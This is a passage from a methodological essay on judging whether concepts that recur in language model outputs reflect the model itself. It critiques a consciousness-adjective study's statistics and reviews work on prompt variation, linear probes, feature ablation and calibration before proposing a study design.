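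- The history instruction told it to focus on writing an informative text about the Roman Empire and remain disciplined.
- The consciousness instruction told it to generate ideas about consciousness as a concept and remain disciplined.

The fourth condition had no opening instruction. In every condition, the researchers then told the model to "describe any current state using EXACTLY 5 adjectives". They made one embedding from each set of five and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of sets within a condition. The mean similarity was 0.657 after the self-referential instruction, 0.628 after the history instruction, 0.587 after the consciousness instruction and 0.603 with no opening instruction.

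The researchers argue that this convergence is hard to explain as role-play. The three model families were trained separately on different data, so the researchers expected them to answer such a vague and unusual request differently. If each model were only telling a suitable story, they would expect that story to reflect its family's training. They suggest the models may instead have settled into a shared "attractor state".

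They also rely on an experiment with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, where they altered features of its internal activity associated with deception and role-play. After the self-referential instruction, the model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. If the claims were role-play, amplifying the features should have made the claims more common. But this experiment is about whether a model claims to be conscious, so it doesn't explain why different models choose similar adjectives.

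Berg and colleagues acknowledge that models might be drawing on human-written descriptions of inner experience. These descriptions could also make the adjectives similar, because models from different companies may have learned from much the same literature on meditation and introspection.

All four means are also close together. Any two lists of five English adjectives about a state have a lot in common, so most of the 0.657 probably comes from the task. The difference of 0.03 to 0.07 between the self-referential condition and the controls still needs explaining.

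### Did the adjectives come from the prompts?

The paper prints one sample set of adjectives for each model and condition, for a total of 35 adjectives per condition. The table shows how many repeat a word from the opening instruction, including other forms of the word, such as "focused" for "focus".

| Opening instruction | Mean similarity | Adjectives repeated from it | Most common adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
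| Self-referential | 0.657 | 14 of 35 | "present" (6 of 7 models) |
| Roman history | 0.628 | 17 of 35 | "informative" (6 of 7) |
| Ideas about consciousness | 0.587 | 1 of 35 | "analytical" (6 of 7) |
| None | 0.603 | 0 of 35 | "analytical" (7 of 7) |

The self-referential and history instructions supplied words that could describe a state, and the models often used those words. These two conditions also had the highest similarity. Shared wording could therefore explain much of the gap between the self-referential condition and the two controls that supplied almost no usable words.

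It doesn't obviously explain the remaining gap of 0.029 over the history control, which has slightly more repeated words. However, ten of the other adjectives in the self-referential condition are "attentive", "concentrated" or "recursive", which are close in meaning to the instruction's "focus" and "loop". Two sets can therefore be similar even if they use different words from this group. These counts are a rough guide, because the printed sets are a small part of the data and the researchers chose them as representative examples.

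The last column is relevant to the claim that the models converged in a way not seen in the controls. With no opening instruction, all seven sample sets contain "analytical", which looks like a default, and six contain "responsive". In the self-referential condition, no adjective appears in all seven. Counting concepts in these samples, instead of measuring similarity, would therefore show a strict core in a control condition and none in the self-referential condition.

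### 9,591 pairs from 139 sets

The comparison with the history control has a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, which would all but rule out chance. But the t-test behind it treats every pair of adjective sets as a separate observation. Berg and colleagues report 9,591 pairs for the self-referential condition, which is the number of pairs in 139 sets (139 × 138 / 2). The counts for the controls likewise match all pairs of 132, 147 and 160 sets. The stated design would give 140 sets in every condition.

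The pairs are not independent because each set belongs to 138 of them. If one model produces an odd set of adjectives, all 138 similarities drop together. A t-test that counts them as 138 separate pieces of evidence underestimates how much the mean would change between repeats of the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.12 for the similarity of single pairs. If 139 sets provide only as much information as 139 independent pairs, and the same holds for the controls, the t-value for the comparison with the history control falls from 15.8 to about 1.9, just short of significance at the 5% level. It falls from 38.5 to about 4.6 for the consciousness control and from 35.1 to about 4.1 for the condition with no opening instruction, so those two differences would remain clear. The correct values could be higher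 or lower, depending on how strongly pairs that share a set resemble each other.

The pairs also include sets from the same model, although the paper presents the result as convergence across models. With 20 sets per model, about one pair in seven would come from a single model. Sets from the same model are likely to be similar, so if the models repeated themselves more after the self-referential instruction, the mean would rise even if they agreed no more with each other. Same-model similarity would have to be about 0.21 higher in the self-referential condition than in the history control to account for the whole gap. That is a large difference, but the paper doesn't report same-model pairs separately, so readers can't rule it out.

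The 20 runs of one model are not independent either, so a claim about language models in general rests on seven models. A more careful analysis would exclude same-model pairs, average the similarity for each of the 21 pairs of different models, and check that the gap remains when any one model is left out.

The comparison with the history control is the most demanding, because only that control gave the models plenty of adjectives to repeat. It is also the least certain, because the gap may be no larger than chance would produce. Berg and colleagues wrote five versions of the self-referential instruction that could help to show whether the adjectives come from the prompt's wording. The versions variously tell the model to focus on focus, attend to attention, notice noticing or observe observation. Models claimed experience at high rates across these versions, but the researchers did not collect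 adjectives for them. If the models call themselves "observant" after one version and "attentive" after another, the adjectives follow the prompt. If the same few adjectives return after every version, shared wording becomes a weaker explanation, though all five versions still direct the model toward attention or awareness.

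## What would show that a recurring concept belongs to the model?

After the friendship researcher took "support" out of her prompts, "trust" still appeared in 19 of 20 responses. If she says that the concept belongs to the model, she could mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What she has for "trust" |
|---|---|---|
| It recurs with these prompts and settings | An accurate count | 20 of 20 responses |
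| It recurs with new wordings and other decoding settings | Counts from prompts and settings that she varies separately | 19 of 20 with four new wordings, at one setting |
| It distinguishes this model from others | Counts from other models with the same prompts, settings and codebook | Nothing yet |
| It corresponds to something inside the model that affects the output | A change to the model's internal activity that changes how often the concept appears | Nothing yet |

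The claims further down the table are harder to establish, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, every model might have an internal feature that leads it to write about trust. The last claim would then be true of every model, even though the concept wouldn't distinguish any of them from the others.

Even an echo satisfies the narrowest claim, since "support" also appeared in all 20 of the original responses. The claim can still be useful, because a company that sends the same prompt to the same model thousands of times a day needs to know what will recur in the answers, whatever the cause.

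### Varying the question, the wording and the sample

A crossed design combines every version of one factor with every version of another, so that a researcher can measure the effect of each. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) used one in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* to test whether models respond to what users want or to how they phrase it. They wrote 15 questions, each with a value they could change, such as the number of deliveries on a route through San Francisco. They combined three values with 50 wordings and collected 50 responses to each combination, or 7,500 per question.

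To produce the wordings, GPT-4o-mini translated each question through two other languages and back into English, then checked that the meaning was the same. From 500 candidates, a program picked 50 that differed greatly from each other. Kunievsky and Evans extracted one number from each response and split the variance of these numbers into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

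Here v is the answer, I is what the user wants to know, and p is the exact prompt. The first part is the variation due to the question, the second is the variation due to wording when the question stays the same, and the third is the variation between responses to the same prompt. As fractions of the total, the three parts add up to 1.

The formula also works for a concept if v is 1 when a response contains it and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the friendship researcher asks about friends and colleagues in four wordings each, and finds "honesty" in these shares of the responses:

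| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Overall, 60% of the responses contain honesty, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The question accounts for 0.04 of this (17%), the wording for 0.01 (4%), and variation between responses to the same prompt for the other 0.19 (79%). Even the wording's 4% corresponds to a drop from 90% to 70% in the share of responses containing honesty among the friendship prompts. With an 80% threshold, honesty would be in the soft core for two of the wordings and outside it for the other two. She should therefore report the share for each wording as well as the variance split.

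Variation between responses to the same prompt was also the largest part of the total variation for all five models that Kunievsky and Evans tested (3 to 70 billion parameters). This is unsurprising because their questions allow many reasonable assumptions.

A small wording effect can also mean that the answer hardly depends on the question. When Kunievsky and Evans asked Llama 3.1 8B how many trucks it would take to move a given number of boxes, wording explained only about 0.4% of the variation in its answers, but adding more boxes barely changed the answers either. Similarly, if "trust" appeared in every response about friends, colleagues and neighbours, there would be no variance to divide between the wording and the question. The researcher therefore needs to include at least one subject for which the concept is sometimes missing.

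Back-translation is meant to preserve meaning, so it would probably leave "support" or a close synonym in every prompt, and she would have to remove the cue separately. She also needs enough responses to each wording. With only five, chance alone would give the observed shares for honesty a variance of about 0.04, four times the variance due to wording.

When answers are categories, such as the image in a metaphor, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy. They measure how much knowing the question reduces uncertainty about the answer, and how much knowing the exact wording reduces it further.

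### 720 prompts built from eight examples

A large set of prompts can contain much less variety than its size suggests. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model, respond to parts of Python, such as the "for" loop. For each part, a program made 720 prompts from only eight structurally different examples by placing each example in 90 surroundings with different names, nesting and neighbouring code. Wilam calls the eight examples cores, but they are unrelated to a semantic core.

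Another 720 prompts contained the same word in a different role, such as "for" inside a comment. Wilam subtracted the average response to these prompts, which removed what the word contributed by itself and left a profile with one number for each neuron.

Wilam then generated both sets again with the same eight examples and new surroundings. The old and new profiles were almost identical, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986. But the comparison can't show what would happen with eight different examples, because both versions use the same ones. Wilam found that the disagreement between the two versions understated the uncertainty, so it calculated intervals by resampling the eight examples instead.

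When Wilam weighted the kinds of surroundings differently, the profile typically moved 2.34 times as far as it did between the two versions. A result can therefore be very repeatable and still depend on the researcher's mix of prompts.

The friendship researcher would face the same problem if she put her four questions into 90 different conversations, because she would have 360 prompts but still only four questions. In Wilam's data, a typical profile had almost stopped changing after 56 of the 720 prompts, so extra contexts added little. The researcher would probably learn more by writing new questions.

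### Telling models apart

Wigler and Tsfasman tested whether you can tell which model wrote a set of lists from the concepts in them. They took the lists that their nine models had written with the five invented personality profiles and grouped them into 4,500 sets, one for each combination of question, model and profile. A classifier matched each set to the model whose average was closest. It was right 87.7% of the time (95% interval 86.7% to 88.6%), compared with 11% for guessing.

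The classifier's accuracy was 98.8% for GPT-4.1 and 97.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 69.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also identified the personality profile more often from Gemini's lists (23.6%) than from GPT-4.1's (1.0%), which suggests that Gemini's choice of concepts depends more on the context. Phrasing may have helped the classifier, since two wordings of the same idea can have slightly different embeddings. But phrasing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models also differed in which codebook concepts they used.

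The concepts in a model's core may not be the ones that distinguish it from other models. If all nine models mention trust in every response, "trust" is in the core of each, and finding it in an anonymous response does not help to identify the model. A concept outside the core can be much more useful. Suppose one model mentions humour in 45% of its responses and another in 10%. If 9 of 20 anonymous responses contain humour, the first model is about 3,400 times as likely as the second to produce such a batch, assuming the responses are independent.

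The friendship researcher could claim that "trust" distinguishes her model only if other models mentioned it less when given the same prompts with the cues removed. She should also compare responses of similar length. The result would only cover the models she tested. The classifier in CHOIR only had to choose among nine known models, which made its task easier.

### Recurring features inside the model

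A researcher with access to a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its responses. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes a text. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from these numbers.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then used a second network to break the activations down into features, each active for only some inputs, and traced which features contributed to a probe's score. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the score appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature.

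Palit and colleagues interpret these features as a shared core that the model uses to represent the concept. But a random feature is an easy baseline to beat, because it is probably irrelevant to most of the prompts. A feature also has to appear in a fair number of prompts to be a good predictor, so part of the difference from random features follows from how the researchers chose the features.

Some recurring features also had little to do with the concept. The most informative one for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but was about equally active for positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues think it detects the kind of text, not the sentiment. Another feature appeared in 71 of the reasoning prompts and in none of the prompts that only required recall. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it was detecting the questions' syntax. An internal feature can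 therefore recur because the prompts are alike, just as a concept can recur in the responses because of a prompt echo.

Prompt templates can also exaggerate an internal difference. An independent researcher compared the features that abstract words ("censorship") and concrete words ("limestone") activate in the very small model Gemma 3 270M. The original prompts used different sentences for the two kinds of word, such as "One of the components of limestone is" for the concrete ones. The two sets of active features hardly overlapped, with a Jaccard index of 0.059. With four other templates that were the same for both kinds of word, the index was between 0.17 and 0.24.

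The separation between abstract and concrete words persisted across all five templates, but it was strongest in the original one. Words presented without a sentence gave an index of 0.154, which is more evidence that the templates did not create the whole difference. Still, about 30% of the features that consistently favoured one kind of word seemed to reflect accidents of the word list, including one that responded to the letter "m".

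A probe can appear to find a concept even in a model that has learned nothing. Wilam trained probes to tell whether a word such as "for" was in its main grammatical role. In a version of the code model with random weights, the probes' median accuracy was 65% or 80%, depending on which activations they used, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled. In the trained model it was above 99%. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy in an untrained model.

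### Changing a feature to test its effect

To show that an internal feature affects the output, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Palit and colleagues removed different groups of features and recorded the probe's score and the model's most likely next token. The table gives their results for two concepts in Gemma 2 2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
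|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Those contributing only to the probe's score | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those contributing only to the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those contributing to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score reduced that score by more than half but never changed the next token. A model can therefore represent a concept without expressing it. For example, it may detect toxic language in a quotation and continue the text with a neutral word such as "removed". Similarly, the friendship researcher might find that a "trust" feature is active for every prompt and that removing it doesn't change the responses.

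The experiment would miss smaller changes in probability and any effect later in the response, because it measures only the most likely next token. The results also varied between models. In Llama, removing the features that contributed only to the truthfulness score had almost no effect on that score.

Interventions need baselines too, because disabling any large group of neurons can damage a model. For each of 16 parts of Python, Wilam disabled the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly and compared the damage with that from disabling random groups of the same size. In the model at the end of its main training, the median increase in loss over the random groups was 0.40 where the grammar fixes the next token, so the correct token was typically about a third less probable.

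Many of these neurons respond to several parts of Python, though, so disabling them may harm the model's predictions more generally. Disabling the neurons for a different part of the language would be a stricter baseline.

The friendship researcher could suppress a "trust" feature, sample new responses to her cue-stripped prompts and count the concepts again. If "trust" becomes much rarer while "humour" and "patience" stay about as common, the feature probably contributes to mentions of trust. She should also suppress an unrelated feature that is equally active and check that "trust" does not fall by as much. She can't run this test if the model's owner doesn't give her access to its internal activity.

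### When frequency is informative

A concept's frequency can be informative even without evidence from inside the model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that the share of a model's sampled answers that agree can be a good estimate of the chance that they are right.

They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if the most common answer makes up 70% of the samples, it should be right on 70% of such questions.

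Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments with questions on mathematics and general knowledge. Base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Chat models were often overconfident. In one model family, preference training made calibration much worse, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning was closer to the base model. Reasoning before answering could make models underconfident. On school mathematics problems, base models' most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of their answers.

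Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the result to pretraining, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If a model gives its most likely answers a probability of 70% but they are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its error. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They also conjecture, with support from experiments, that pretraining usually finds such adjustments if the model can predict its own range of answers before it starts writing.

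The proof does not require a prompt to have a correct answer. It compares the model's output with the texts that actually follow a prompt, and it allows any way of sorting them, such as by whether they mention trust. A question about what makes a good friend has no correct answer, so the share of responses that mention trust can't estimate the chance that this answer is right. If the result carries over to open questions, a base model's share would instead estimate how often people mention trust when they write about friendship. It would not measure how important trust is to friendship or to the model.

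The experiments don't test this, because all their questions have known answers. Researchers could test it by comparing how often concepts appear in a base model's answers and in human answers to many open questions. Even a calibrated model could be wrong about any single question, because calibration is an average over many. For example, it could mention trust too often in answers about friendship and too rarely in answers about marriage.

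The friendship researcher also has less reason to expect calibration, because she used a chat model. She can't conclude from 19 out of 20 responses that 95% of people would mention trust, and many of the people she asked didn't mention it.

### A study design

The friendship researcher could repeat her study in seven steps:

1. Fix the prompt family and the threshold before sampling. She writes 40 wordings of her question and records the model, the settings, the number of responses and the share that will count as a soft core, such as 80%. She also records which of the four claims she wants to test. Wigler and Tsfasman recommend that future studies register their prompts in advance.

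2. Hold out some of the wordings. She picks 20 at random and puts them aside, then uses responses to the other 20 to build the codebook and choose the concepts to test. Only the held-out wordings count toward the result. She will have named the concepts before seeing those responses, so she needs to correct only for the number she tests.

3. Strip the cues. For each held-out wording, she writes a second version without the suspected words or close synonyms, and asks other people whether the two versions ask the same thing. She keeps both versions so that she can compare them in pairs.

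4. Sweep the decoding settings. If the company lets her change the settings, she runs the same prompts at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, then at the settings that people normally use.

5. Validate the extraction before looking at the totals. She has people code a sample of the responses blind, and repeats the count with a finer and a coarser codebook.

6. Run the baselines that match her claim. She collects responses about colleagues and answers from people. If she wants to claim that a concept is distinctive, she adds other models, and for a claim about the model's internal features she adds an intervention with a control.

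7. Report how common each concept is, with an interval. She gives the share for each wording and setting, and calculates the interval by resampling whole wordings instead of single responses. If every response contains the concept, resampling gives an interval with no width, so she should use the lower bound for a full count, with the number of wordings as N. For 20 wordings the bound is 86%, and she would need 59 to raise it to 95%. She should also publish the responses.
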